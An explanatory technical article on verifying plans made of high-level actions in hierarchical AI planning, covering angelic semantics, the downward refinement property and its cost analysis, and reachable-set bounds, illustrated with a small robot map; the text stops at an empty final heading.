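# Angelic semantics and downward refinement: verifying plans made of high-level actions

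## What is a high-level action, and what can be proved about a plan made of them?

Hierarchical planning is a family of AI methods in which a program decides on large steps first and works out their details afterwards. A household robot tidying a room can decide to move a bottle to the table and then a book to the shelf before it plans any movement of its wheels or arm. Researchers call these large steps high-level actions, or HLAs. It remains hard to tell whether a plan made of HLAs will work before most of its details are decided.

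Two ideas address that difficulty. Angelic semantics describes an HLA by the set of states the planner could reach by choosing how to carry it out. The downward refinement property guarantees that, if the problem has a concrete solution, the planner can refine any abstract solution into a concrete one. Both concern reaching a goal. Safety raises a further problem, because a description of the states in which an action can end may leave out a collision halfway through it.

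### States, actions and refinements

A state describes the whole situation at one moment, in as much detail as the planner uses. For the tidying robot, it includes the position of the base, the angles of the joints and the location of every object. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, describe a planning problem in the usual way, as a collection of states, a set of operators that lead from one state to another, an initial state and a goal. Many states usually satisfy the goal, since a room can be tidy with the robot parked anywhere in it.

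A primitive action is one the agent can execute directly, with a known effect in each state. *R-HTN* (2026) represents such an action as a function $a$, where $a(s)$ is the next state if the action is applicable in state $s$ and empty otherwise. A sequence of primitive actions solves the problem if each action is applicable in the state reached by the actions before it and the last state satisfies the goal.

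An HLA has a set of refinements, which are more detailed sequences that may replace it, rather than a single effect of this kind. *Combined Task and Motion Planning for Mobile Manipulation* (Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, 2010) gives the example of a robot tidying a room. Planning starts from one top-level HLA, Act. While some object is out of place, Act has one refinement of the form "MoveToGoal(object), then Act again" for each such object. Once everything is in place, its only refinement is the empty sequence. MoveToGoal(bottle) becomes GoPick(bottle) followed by GoPlace(bottle, position), with one refinement for each position in the bottle's goal region. If the bottle is within reach, GoPick becomes just Pick. If not, the robot must first tuck in its arm and drive to a spot near the bottle. Pick becomes primitive actions that move the arm into a grasp at some angle, close the gripper and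 raise the torso.

A primitive refinement contains only primitive actions, and a high-level plan is a sequence with at least one HLA. The planner must choose one refinement for every HLA before the robot can execute the plan. Some of these choices are continuous. For example, Pick's grasp angle can be any number between −1 and 1 radians, so Pick has infinitely many refinements. Wolfe and colleagues make the search finite by randomly sampling these refinements.

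The hierarchy also limits which plans the planner can find. This one has no refinement in which the robot puts an object down in a temporary spot to clear the way for another, so the planner can't solve a tidying problem that needs such a move, even though a solution exists.

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the most widely used formalism of this type, HLAs are called compound tasks and the rules that generate their refinements are called methods. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) notes that some authors write "abstract" for compound tasks and "elementary" or "concrete" for primitive ones. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines an HTN problem as a domain, an initial state and a sequence of tasks to carry out. The problem need not include a goal state, whereas in angelic semantics the question is whether a plan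 reaches one.

### Why planners use a hierarchy

Planners use high-level actions to find long plans. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley thesis, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key. Searching through sequences of such small actions will not find that plan, but searching through sequences such as "pass the exams, write the thesis" might.

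If a plan has ten HLAs and each has five primitive refinements, the plan stands for $5^{10}$ detailed plans, nearly ten million. A planner that can accept or reject the high-level plan without refining it doesn't have to check each of them separately.

Bacchus and Yang calculate how much search this can save. If the planner has $b$ actions to try at each step and the concrete solution is $L$ steps long, direct search examines on the order of $b^L$ sequences. Now suppose there are $n$ levels and each step at one level expands into $k$ steps at the next, so that $L = k^n$. Each expansion is a separate search through about $b^k$ sequences, and there are $1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1}$ expansions. With $b$, $k$ and $n$ all equal to 3, the solution has 27 steps. Direct search has about 7.6 trillion sequences to examine, while the hierarchical planner does 13 searches of 27 sequences each, or 351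 in all. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Knoblock, 1991) had already shown that, under suitable assumptions, hierarchy cuts the search from exponential in the length of the solution to linear.

These analyses make the strong assumptions that the small searches don't interfere with each other and that the planner never has to return to a higher level because an abstract solution has no working details. They also concern a slightly different kind of hierarchy, in which the abstract level ignores some preconditions of ordinary actions and the planner later inserts the missing steps between them. Even there the gain is not certain. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Backstrom and Jonsson, 1995) constructs a family of problems with $n$ basic facts and, for each problem, two hierarchies that never force the planner to backtrack between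 levels. The planner finds a solution of $n$ steps with one hierarchy, but the shortest it can produce with the other has $2^{n/2+1} - 2$ steps. For 20 facts, the solutions have 20 and 2,046 steps.

Measured running times are similarly mixed. *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, by Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, tests planners in a grid world where a robot moves objects between four tables. With three objects, the best plan has 72 primitive actions. LAMA, a planner without a hierarchy, took a median of 382 seconds to find it. Their hierarchical planner DASH-A*, which uses angelic descriptions to discard bad plans early, took 8 seconds. SAHTN, an earlier hierarchical planner of theirs that has no such descriptions, took 657 seconds, longer than LAMA.

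SAHTN cannot judge a high-level plan without expanding it, and a plan that looks sensible may be impossible to carry out. In *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell imagine a one-armed robot that has to move a cookbook from the counter to the shelf and a remote control from the shelf to the coffee table. Shelving the book first may block the remote, and then no choice of grasps and arm paths will make the plan work. SAHTN can detect this only by refining the plan down to motor commands, which made it prohibitively slow beyond about five objects.

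Hierarchy is just as common in robots that learn from data. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, calls hierarchical decomposition a dominant paradigm. In one system it covers, a vision-language model splits an instruction into subtasks and a second model controls the robot. In *H-JEPA* (2026), both levels are learned, and the upper level's predicted states become the lower level's subgoals. The upper level can set a subgoal without proof that the lower level can reach it, so the cookbook problem arises here too.

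### A map with seven locations

A much smaller robot example makes the later arguments easy to check by hand. The robot starts at location 1 and must reach location 7. Each arrow on the map is a primitive action, and the state is just the robot's location.

```
         +---> 2 ----+
         |           v
    1 ---+---> 4 --> 5 ---> 7
         |
         +---> 3 --> 6
```

The high-level plan is Cross, then Finish. In the basic version of the example, Cross has two refinements, the routes 1-2-5 and 1-3-6. Finish takes the robot from 5 to 7, and the robot cannot execute it from 6. Location 2 is forbidden, perhaps because it is a stairwell or a spot where people stand. A second version of the example adds a third refinement of Cross, the route 1-4-5.

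Location 2 is neither where Cross starts nor where it can end. The robot is there only in the middle of the action.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Calling a high-level plan "verified" may mean any of three things. Let $s_0$ be the start state, $G$ the set of goal states and $F$ the set of forbidden states.

1. Some primitive refinement of the plan is executable from $s_0$ and ends in $G$. A planner needs to know this before it commits to the plan and drops the alternatives.
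2. Some primitive refinement is executable from $s_0$, ends in $G$ and never enters $F$ on the way. The operator of a robot that will choose its own details near a hazard needs this, together with a method for finding the refinement in question.
3. No primitive refinement ever enters $F$, whether or not it reaches the goal. An engineer who passes the plan to a controller whose choices she cannot dictate needs this.

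A plan can have a refinement that reaches the goal without having a safe one that does, because every successful refinement may pass through a hazard. Proving that all refinements are safe isn't enough either, since they may all get stuck somewhere harmless. If some refinement reaches the goal and every refinement is safe, then a safe, successful refinement must exist. But requiring every refinement to be safe is often too strict, because a rich hierarchy nearly always contains some foolish way of doing things. For example, a robot that can drive anywhere in the room has refinements that go through the cat's water bowl, and the owner does not mind as long as the robot picks another.

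In textbook usage, a high-level plan is valid if some implementation of it achieves the goal. Lascarides gives this definition in *Planning and acting in the real world*, a set of lecture slides from Edinburgh. Forbidden states are not part of the definition, though a modeller can sometimes build them in, for instance by making every primitive move into location 2 inapplicable.

In HTN research, "plan verification" instead means checking whether a finished sequence of primitive actions is a legitimate refinement of the given tasks. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from plan existence, which asks whether the tasks have any executable refinement, and state reachability, which asks whether a given target state can come about. In its example of going to work, one must leave the house, by the stairs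 or the elevator, before travelling. Brand and colleagues prove that plan verification is NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast general method. This holds even when all the tasks are primitive, leaving no refinements to choose, and have no preconditions or effects. The problem is already this hard when the tasks form several separate chains that the planner may interleave freely. The seven-location example avoids this difficulty because Cross and Finish come in a fixed order.

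### What the basic theory assumes

All three claims are about refinements, and a refinement can be used to check them only if it has one definite outcome. The basic theory makes three assumptions to ensure this.

Angelic semantics assumes that the start state is known, but for the tidying robot, Wolfe and colleagues assume only that the initial state of the room is known "(approximately)".

It also takes primitive actions to be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always gives the same next state. Everything still open in a high-level plan is then the planner's own to decide, and "some refinement reaches the goal" is good news. Without this assumption the word "some" loses most of its value. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) deals with incomplete knowledge and uncertain effects, and there an "optimistic" plan is one that reaches the goal in at least one possible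 course of events. Executing it may fail, because the agent does not get to pick the course of events. A "secure" plan has to succeed from every legal initial state and in every course of events. With one known start and deterministic actions a sequence of primitive actions has only one possible course, and the two notions coincide. (In angelic semantics "optimistic" has another meaning altogether: it describes an estimate of what an HLA can reach that may be too generous.)

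The last assumption is that the model of the primitive actions is correct. On a real robot, this is the least reliable of the three. The planner of Wolfe and colleagues models a grasp as if the object were exactly where the state description puts it, but the robot looks for the object with a laser range-finder when it executes the grasp. The planner models driving with a static map, but the base avoids obstacles on its own as it moves. When an action failed on their prototype, a simple control program retried it. A proof about a high-level plan therefore holds for the real robot only as far as these models do.

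## When can every abstract solution be refined into a concrete one?

If every abstract solution could be refined into a concrete one, a planner could commit to a high-level plan as soon as it found one that solves the problem at the abstract level. This guarantee is easiest to study in a hierarchy without high-level actions, where both levels have the same primitive actions but the planner ignores some of their preconditions at the abstract level.

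### Planning with some preconditions missing

Earl Sacerdoti introduced this method in 1974 with a program called ABSTRIPS. As Helmert (2006) describes it in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, the planner starts at the top level by finding a plan that ignores almost all preconditions. Each level below restores some of them, and the planner inserts actions to satisfy any that the plan doesn't already meet. At the lowest level, every precondition has been restored and the plan is concrete.

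Bacchus and Yang use the example of a robot that moves between rooms. Its action "go" takes it from the room it is in to the next through a connecting door, which must be open. "Open" requires a closed door and "close" an open one, and the robot can do either from anywhere. Suppose the abstract level ignores whether doors are open. The robot is in room 1, the door to room 2 is closed, and the goal is to be in room 2 with the door closed. At the abstract level, "go" alone solves the problem. When the planner takes the state of the door into account again, the plan has two gaps, because the door must be opened before the robot can go through it and then closed to meet the goal. Inserting "open" before "go" and "close" after it gives a concrete solution of three steps.

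Now suppose two closed doors, A and B, connect the rooms. A has a working handle, but B is permanently locked. At the abstract level there are two one-step solutions, "go through A" and "go through B", and nothing at that level distinguishes them. If the planner picks B, it can't insert any action that will open the door, so it has to return to the abstract level and find another solution. Researchers call this backtracking across levels.

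### What the property guarantees

A hierarchy has the downward refinement property (DRP) if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without backtracking across levels. Bacchus and Yang (1991) define the property in *The Downward Refinement Property*.

The word "refine" needs some care. Otherwise a planner could throw the abstract plan away, start from scratch and call the result a refinement. In their longer treatment, Bacchus and Yang therefore require that the abstract plan can be recovered from the detailed one: drop the restored preconditions again, delete the actions that no longer serve a purpose, and the abstract plan must come back. They also consider only abstract solutions from which one cannot delete any single action without spoiling the plan. Write $\Sigma_i(P)$ for the set of such solutions to a problem $P$ at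 level $i$, where level 0 is the concrete one. The DRP then states:

$$\text{if } \Sigma_0(P) \neq \emptyset, \text{ then every } \pi \in \Sigma_i(P) \text{ with } i > 0 \text{ has a refinement in } \Sigma_{i-1}(P).$$

Applying this at each level refines any abstract solution into a concrete one, so the planner can take the first abstract solution it finds and discard the rest.

The opening condition matters more than it may seem. Brick up door A, so that only the locked door remains. The robot can no longer reach room 2, yet "go through B" still solves the problem at the abstract level. The DRP imposes no requirement here, because the problem has no concrete solution. Finding an abstract solution is therefore no proof that a problem is solvable, even in a hierarchy with the DRP. To conclude that some refinement reaches the goal, one also needs a separate reason to believe that the goal is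 within reach, for instance that a person has already done the same task with the same robot. (Angelic semantics avoids this gap by proving, for a particular plan, that the states it needs are truly reachable.)

### The same guarantee in the other direction

An abstraction has the upward solution property if every problem with a concrete solution also has an abstract one. Helmert traces the property to 1991 work by Josh Tenenberg and finds it surprising that some abstractions of the time lacked something so basic. ABSTRIPS-style hierarchies always have it, because a plan that satisfies all the preconditions also satisfies any subset of them. A concrete solution is therefore also a solution at every higher level.

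Neither the upward solution property nor the DRP implies the other. The house with one working door and one locked door has the upward solution property, since its abstraction only drops preconditions, but it lacks the DRP. The reverse happens if a planner's abstract map omits a doorway that is the only way to the goal. A concrete solution then exists but an abstract one does not, so the upward solution property fails. The DRP still holds for this problem because there are no abstract solutions to refine.

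If the upward solution property holds and a complete search finds no abstract solution, the planner can conclude that the problem is unsolvable without searching again at the concrete level. The DRP helps when the abstract search succeeds, because the planner can then refine the abstract solution it found into a concrete one, provided the problem is solvable.

### Checking a hierarchy

Bacchus and Yang check for the DRP by looking at pairs of neighbouring actions, since nobody can try every abstract solution to every problem. Suppose an action $a$ comes just before an action $a'$ in an abstract plan, and let $\sigma$ be the abstract facts that hold between them. At the level below, $a$ leaves the world in some more detailed state $s$ that agrees with $\sigma$, but $a'$ may need details that $s$ lacks. They require that, from every such $s$, some sequence of lower-level actions leads to a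 state where $a'$ is executable, and that every state along the way agrees with $\sigma$. If this holds for all neighbouring actions, counting the start and the goal as actions, the hierarchy has the DRP.

To prove this, we fill each gap with the sequence that the condition provides. These sequences never change an abstract fact, so the facts that later abstract actions rely on still hold. The condition covers every detailed state $s$, so a suitable sequence exists whatever details the earlier insertions have changed. If we then drop the details, the inserted actions no longer serve a purpose, and removing them gives back the original abstract plan.

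The requirement that all states agree with $\sigma$ is strict. If the robot had to fetch a key from room 3 to open a door in room 1, the trip would not count as filling the gap, because the robot's room is an abstract fact and the trip would change it.

Checking the condition in full would still mean solving planning problems of unlimited length. Bacchus and Yang therefore derive tests that need only the definitions of the actions and run in polynomial time. One test, $k$-ary necessary connectivity, takes each pair of actions that could be neighbours in an abstract plan and searches for a sequence of $k$ actions that fills the gap between them. With $m$ actions there are at most $m^k$ such sequences for each pair, so the work is polynomial for a fixed $k$ but grows exponentially with $k$.

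The robot's three actions pass the test when every door has a working handle. Only "go" changes an abstract fact, so we only need to check pairs of "go" actions, such as moving from room 1 to room 2 and then from room 2 to room 3. The second move needs an open door. If the door is closed, the robot can use "open" between the two moves, which takes one step and leaves the robot where it is. Every other pair works the same way, so $k = 1$ is enough.

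With door B locked, the same actions fail the test. One failing pair has the robot enter room 1 through A and then leave through B. The two moves fit together at the abstract level, because the first ends in the room where the second begins. But the second requires B to be open, and no sequence of actions, however long, can open it, so the DRP is violated. A failed test doesn't always prove a violation, because passing is sufficient for the DRP but not necessary. If unlocking a door took four steps, a test with $k = 3$ would fail even though the planner could always open the door.

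Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues observe in *Computing Abstraction Hierarchies by Numerical Simulation* that relatively few hierarchies have the downward refinement property (DRP), and Helmert writes that one can rarely guarantee it in actual planning domains. Abstractions learned from examples are not guaranteed to have it either.

### The price of unrefinable solutions

When the DRP fails, the planner has to try several abstract solutions. Suppose each one is refinable with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $E$ be the average number the planner must try. It always tries one, and with probability $1-p$ it is back where it started, so

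$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If a fraction $p$ of the abstract solutions are refinable, the planner tries $1/p$ of them on average, or four when $p$ is a quarter. Let $C$ be the time it takes to find one abstract solution and try to refine it, and $D$ the time it takes to search for a concrete solution directly. The hierarchy saves time on average when $C/p$ is less than $D$.

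Real planners choose from a limited pool and do not retry failed candidates, which helps a little. Bacchus and Yang prove that with $B$ candidates, $m$ of them good, the planner tries an average of $(B-m)/(m+1)$ bad ones before the first good one. With one good candidate among nine, that average is four, whereas independent tries with $p = 1/9$ would average eight.

Their full model has several levels. Each solution has $B$ possible refinements at the next level and is refinable with probability $p$. As in their basic analysis, there are $n$ rounds of refinement, and each gap takes $k$ new actions to fill, which means searching about $b^k$ sequences. The total search is on the order of $b^k k^{n-1}$ if $p = 1$, meaning the DRP holds, or if $p$ is below $1/B$. For $p$ between $1/B$ and 1, the bound grows by a factor of up to $(pB)^{n-1}$.

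*The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) calls this middle region a phase boundary. Abstraction speeds up the search considerably when abstract solutions are almost always or almost never refinable, but it need not help in between. The planner makes few mistakes when refinements usually succeed, and it detects its mistakes early when they usually fail. In the middle region, it can follow a bad plan through several levels before the plan fails. The low-probability region has little practical value because an abstract solution usually has many possible refinements, so $1/B$ is close to zero.

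The size of this effect depends on a simplification in the model. Bacchus and Yang estimate the work wasted on a dead end by assuming that the solution at its top is refinable with probability $p$, like any other. But a solution at the top of a dead end is less likely than others to be refinable. The table gives the average number of gap searches for $B = 10$, $k = 3$ and $n = 4$, when a concrete solution of 81 steps exists. The second column uses their formulas, and the third uses the same model with the probability corrected.

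| $p$ | Original formula | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 311 | 270 |
| 0.2 | 694 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 927 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 323 | 44 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

With the correction, the hard region shrinks to low values of $p$, and the penalty at $p = 0.5$ is a factor of two rather than the 23 given by the original formula. But the correction assumes that failures are independent, and in practice they often aren't. If an abstract plan requires going through a locked door, so does every refinement of it. Suppose the planner decides how to move a box at two intermediate levels, with ten options at each, and considers the door only at the bottom. It may try a hundred refinements that all fail because of the door. The original formula overestimates the penalty for the model it came from, but it may be closer to the penalty in practice.

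With three actions to try at each step, even 927 gap searches involve only about 25,000 sequences, compared with more than $10^{38}$ for a direct search to depth 81. Bacchus and Yang conclude that the greatest benefit of a hierarchy comes from breaking a problem into small, independent parts. If the parts interact, the planner has to solve them together, and the advantage can disappear even when every abstract solution can be refined.

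### Building better hierarchies

According to the model, a hierarchy is better if failures are rare or show up early. Bacchus and Yang wrote a program, HIGHPOINT, that chooses hierarchies this way. It starts from ALPINE, a program that Knoblock (1994) presents in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*. ALPINE's hierarchies have ordered monotonicity, meaning that every refinement of an abstract plan leaves the facts established at the abstract level unchanged. Knoblock points out that this does not guarantee that a refinement exists. HIGHPOINT estimates how often one exists by sampling pairs of actions and giving a planner limited time to fill the gap between them. It then arranges the levels so that refinement becomes more likely to succeed further down, and merges two levels if refinement between them fails too often.

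Bacchus and Yang compared HIGHPOINT with ALPINE on three kinds of problem. In the first, a robot moves boxes through doors, some of them locked. HIGHPOINT's hierarchy makes the planner deal with the doors before it chooses whether to carry or pull a box, and planning was almost twice as fast as with ALPINE's hierarchy. In the second, the task was to print files in an office where most machines were out of reach of a power outlet, and planning was more than three times as fast. In the third, air cargo had to change terminals at airports where this was often impossible, and planning was about four times as fast. This gain, the largest of the three, came from giving up the hierarchy, because HIGHPOINT had merged the only two levels that mattered.

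When Bundy and colleagues ran the box-moving problems again, they found a smaller difference. With two doors locked, finding eight-step plans took an average of 39 seconds with ALPINE's hierarchy and 29 with HIGHPOINT's. A few problems with extensive backtracking accounted for all of ALPINE's disadvantage. When the robot could open every door, the two programs produced the same hierarchy and the planner never backtracked. Because HIGHPOINT relies on sampling, it took 22 seconds to build that hierarchy, while ALPINE took a hundredth of a second.

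### Refinable, but exponentially longer

Even when the DRP guarantees that refinement will succeed, the resulting plan can be much longer than necessary. Backstrom and Jonsson compared two hierarchies that both have the DRP, and one leads to exponentially longer plans than the other.

The smallest interesting case has four facts, $p_0$ to $p_3$, all false at the start. Each action makes one fact true or false, and the goal is to make $p_2$ and $p_3$ true. The planner can change $p_0$ and $p_1$ at any time, but it can make $p_3$ true only while both are false, and $p_2$ only while both are true. The shortest plan achieves $p_3$, then $p_0$ and $p_1$, then $p_2$, which takes four steps. A hierarchy with $p_3$ at the top gives this plan, because the planner achieves the most abstract fact first and keeps that order as it refines. If $p_2$ is at the top, the planner has to make $p_0$ and $p_1$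 true, achieve $p_2$, make both false again and then achieve $p_3$, which takes six steps. In larger problems, $p_0$ and $p_1$ have the same kind of conditions on two further facts, and the pattern repeats for each pair below. Each extra pair adds two steps to the good plan and more than doubles the length of the bad one.

HIGHPOINT cannot distinguish between the two hierarchies, because every abstract solution is refinable in both and its estimate of $p$ is therefore 1 for each. ALPINE may produce either. Backstrom and Jonsson also prove that choosing the best of the hierarchies ALPINE could produce is NP-hard. An ordinary planner that uses a simple general-purpose heuristic and no hierarchy solves these planning problems in polynomial time. Knoblock's proof that hierarchy can make search linear avoids this difficulty because it assumes that the hierarchical plan is at most a constant factor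 longer than the shortest one.

### What counts as a solution

In all these results, a solution is a sequence of executable actions that ends in a goal state. The DRP guarantees that such a refinement exists but places no condition on the states in between. On the basic map with seven locations, the only refinement of "Cross, then Finish" that reaches location 7 is the route 1-2-5-7. This route is enough for the DRP, even though it passes through the forbidden location 2.

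If the modeller builds safety into the problem by making moves into location 2 inapplicable, the basic map has no concrete solution, so the DRP doesn't require "Cross, then Finish" to have a safe refinement. On the second version of the map, the route 1-4-5-7 is a concrete solution, so the DRP does require one.

Adding such a rule can also make a hierarchy lose the DRP. Suppose both doors between the two rooms have working handles, but people stand behind door B and the robot must not use it. If the abstract level ignores this rule, "go through B" is still an abstract solution, but it can no longer be refined into a concrete one.

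## How can a high-level plan be proved to work before its details are chosen?

The downward refinement property (DRP) applies to a whole hierarchy, and few hierarchies have it. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007), in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, evaluate individual plans instead. Their angelic semantics often lets a planner prove that a high-level plan works, or that it can't, without choosing any refinements.

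### The reachable set

Write $\text{Reach}(s,h)$ for the reachable set of an HLA $h$ from a state $s$. It contains every state in which some primitive refinement of $h$ can end when it starts in $s$. The definition covers primitive actions too. Their reachable set contains one state if the action is applicable in $s$, and is empty otherwise. On the basic map with seven locations, where Cross has the two routes 1-2-5 and 1-3-6,

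$$\text{Reach}(1,\text{Cross})=\{5,6\},\quad \text{Reach}(5,\text{Finish})=\{7\},\quad \text{Reach}(6,\text{Finish})=\emptyset.$$

Finish starts wherever Cross ends, so we also need the reachable set from a set of states $S$. This is the union of what the planner can reach from each member:

$$\text{Reach}(S,h)=\bigcup_{s\in S}\text{Reach}(s,h).$$

For a plan with several actions, we apply this rule one action at a time. Lascarides (2020), in *Planning and Acting in the Real World II*, writes it for two actions as

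$$\text{Reach}(s,[h_1,h_2])=\bigcup_{s'\in \text{Reach}(s,h_1)}\text{Reach}(s',h_2).$$

On the map, this gives $\text{Reach}(5,\text{Finish})\cup\text{Reach}(6,\text{Finish})=\{7\}\cup\emptyset=\{7\}$. The plan can reach location 7, so it works even though location 6 is a dead end.

The rule is correct because a primitive refinement of the plan is any refinement of $h_1$ followed by any refinement of $h_2$ that is executable where the first one ended. If the hierarchy restricted which refinements could go together, the rule would also count combinations that the hierarchy forbids. Suppose a two-armed robot has to fetch a box and hand it over with the same arm. If the state doesn't record which arm holds the box, the union will include plans that fetch with the left arm and hand over with the right. The modeller has to put such links into the state or into the actions' parameters. The tidying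 robot's hierarchy does this by using the same bottle in both GoPick(bottle) and GoPlace(bottle, position).

An HLA can have many more refinements than end states. One of Lascarides's examples is Navigate, which moves a robot to a given square on a grid. Its refinements are to stop if the robot is already there, or to move one square and then Navigate again. Since the robot may wander back and forth, there can be infinitely many routes, but they all end on the same square. A planner that knows the target is reachable therefore knows where the robot will end up, and can plan what comes next without choosing a route.

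### Why the choice is called angelic

After Cross, the robot can be at 5 or 6, and Finish works only from 5. Whether the plan succeeds depends on who picks the route. If the planner picks, it takes the route to 5 and the plan works. If someone picks by tossing a fair coin, the plan works half the time. If an adversary picks, the robot ends up at 6 and the plan always fails. The set of possible states is $\{5,6\}$ in all three cases, but the planner needs Finish to work from only one of them, while a plan that must withstand an adversary needs it to work from both.

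An angelic choice is one that leads to success whenever any option does. A planner can make such a choice by looking ahead. It must choose the route of Cross before the robot moves, and by then it knows that Finish comes next. The set $\{5,6\}$ therefore represents a decision that the planner has postponed.

The word "angelic" comes from the theory of programming. Ribeiro (2014), in *Angelic Processes*, describes angelic choice as one that avoids failure whenever possible, and traces the concept to automata theory and Turing machines. A nondeterministic Turing machine accepts its input if at least one of its possible runs does. Lecture slides from the University of Washington credit Robert Floyd with bringing the idea into programming in 1967, with a "choose" command that picks whatever value lets the program finish successfully. According to *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism*, Floyd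 wanted to hide the details of backtracking search. A program that places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another could simply "choose" a square for each queen.

*Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* proposes that programmers write "choose" wherever they can't yet compute a value, check whether the program has any successful run, and replace the choices with ordinary code until none remain. A hierarchical planner replaces high-level actions with more detailed ones in much the same way.

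Programming theorists also study the opposite case, called demonic choice. *Refinement calculus, part I* allows angelic and demonic statements in the same program and interprets them as a game. A planner needs both kinds of choice when the environment decides part of an action's outcome. If actions are deterministic and the start state is known, every open choice is angelic.

### Upper and lower bounds

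With exact reachable sets, we could answer the question completely, but they are usually too large to write down and too hard to compute. Suppose the tidying robot has ten objects to put away and each has 100 acceptable positions. The top-level action Act can then end in up to $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, arrangements, not counting the robot's own possible final positions.

Computing an HLA's reachable set can also be as hard as planning without a hierarchy. For example, an HLA might have the refinements "do nothing" and "take any primitive action, then do this HLA again". Its reachable set contains every state the agent can reach from its starting state, so knowing the set is enough to tell which goals are achievable. *Classical Planning* (2010), a textbook chapter, notes that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard even if no action can make a fact false. A planner that had to solve that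 problem first would save no work by using a high-level plan.

Marthi and colleagues therefore bound the set from both sides. An optimistic description $\text{Reach}^+$ contains every reachable state and possibly others. A pessimistic description $\text{Reach}^-$ contains only reachable states and may leave some out. For every start state $s$,

$$\text{Reach}^-(s,h)\subseteq \text{Reach}(s,h)\subseteq \text{Reach}^+(s,h).$$

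A simple optimistic description of Act is "every object is somewhere in its goal region, and the robot is anywhere". It includes impossible arrangements in which two objects overlap, as an upper bound may. A pessimistic description could be a single arrangement with plenty of space around each object, provided the robot can produce it from the given start state. Primitive actions don't need approximating, since both bounds can equal the exact set.

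### Two theorems

To evaluate a plan $p=[h_1,\dots,h_n]$, the planner starts from $s_0$ and applies the descriptions one after another, taking unions as before. Write $R_i$ for the exact reachable set after the first $i$ actions, $L_i$ for the set obtained from the pessimistic descriptions, and $U_i$ for the one from the optimistic descriptions. Let $G$ be the set of goal states. Then:

- **Rejection theorem.** If $U_n$ contains no state in $G$, no primitive refinement of $p$ reaches the goal.
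- **Commitment theorem.** If $L_n$ contains a state in $G$, some primitive refinement of $p$ is executable from $s_0$ and reaches the goal.

Both follow from the claim that $L_i\subseteq R_i\subseteq U_i$ for every $i$, which we can prove by induction on the length of the plan.

With no actions, the only reachable state is the start, so $L_0=R_0=U_0=\{s_0\}$ and the claim holds.

Now suppose $L_{i-1}\subseteq R_{i-1}$, and consider the next action $h_i$. Take any state $t$ in $L_i$. By definition, $L_{i-1}$ contains a state $s$ such that $t$ is in $\text{Reach}^-(s,h_i)$. By assumption, $s$ is truly reachable. Since the pessimistic description is a lower bound, $t$ is in $\text{Reach}(s,h_i)$. So $t$ is truly reachable, and $L_i\subseteq R_i$.

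For the other half, take any $t$ in $R_i$. There is a state $s$ in $R_{i-1}$ such that $t$ is in $\text{Reach}(s,h_i)$. This $s$ is also in $U_{i-1}$. Because the optimistic description is an upper bound, $t$ is also in $\text{Reach}^+(s,h_i)$. So $t$ is in $U_i$, and therefore $R_i\subseteq U_i$.

If $U_n$ contains no goal state, neither does its subset $R_n$, which gives the rejection theorem. If $L_n$ contains a goal state, so does its superset $R_n$. Every state in $R_n$ is by definition the end of some executable primitive refinement, so at least one such refinement reaches the goal, which gives the commitment theorem.

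The proof uses only an HLA's two bounds, so it doesn't matter how many refinements the HLA has, even if there are infinitely many. Once an HLA's bounds are established, a planner can use them in every plan that contains that HLA.

A plan is undecided when $U_n$ contains a goal state but $L_n$ doesn't. It may or may not have a working refinement, and the planner has to replace an HLA with something more detailed to find out. If the descriptions are true, $L_n\subseteq U_n$, so $L_n$ can't contain a goal state when $U_n$ has none. If the planner finds such a case, at least one description is wrong.

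Long plans are more likely to be undecided. Unreachable states that enter $U_i$ can lead to further unreachable states at the next action. If the pessimistic set $L_i$ becomes empty, it stays empty to the end of the plan, so one HLA without a useful pessimistic description is enough to prevent a proof, however well the modeller has described the others.

### Cross, then Finish

We can check each case by hand on the map. Suppose both descriptions of Finish are exact, the goal is location 7, and location 2 is an ordinary place where the robot may go.

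If the pessimistic description of Cross from location 1 is $\{5\}$, the pessimistic set after Finish is $\{7\}$, so the plan works by the commitment theorem. The description leaves out location 6, which the robot can also reach, but the proof is valid without it.

A lower bound can be correct and still omit the states a plan needs. The pessimistic description $\{6\}$, for example, is correct because the robot can reach 6. But Finish reaches no state from 6, so the pessimistic set becomes empty. With the optimistic description $\{5,6\}$, the optimistic set after Finish is $\{7\}$, so the plan is undecided. The planner then replaces Cross with each of its routes in turn and finds that 1-2-5 followed by Finish works.

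If the goal were location 4 instead, the optimistic set after both actions would still be $\{7\}$. That set doesn't contain 4, so the planner could discard the plan without looking at any route.

If the goal is 7 again but the optimistic description of Cross is given as $\{6\}$, the optimistic set after Finish is empty, and the planner rejects a plan that works. The theorem doesn't apply here because $\{6\}$ leaves out the reachable location 5 and so isn't an upper bound.

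A false lower bound causes the opposite error. Suppose a closed door blocks the way from 2 to 5, so that Cross can only end at 6, but its pessimistic description is still $\{5\}$. The planner wrongly accepts the plan as proven, drops the alternatives, and then finds no refinement that reaches 7. Leaving the optimistic description at $\{5,6\}$ does much less damage. It is still a true upper bound, though looser than necessary, and the planner has to do some extra work before it can reject the plan.

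These sets contain only the states in which actions end. The reachable set of Cross is $\{5,6\}$ on both maps, even though the second version adds the route 1-4-5, which avoids location 2. The added route matters if location 2 is forbidden, but the two theorems cannot account for it.

### Writing the descriptions down

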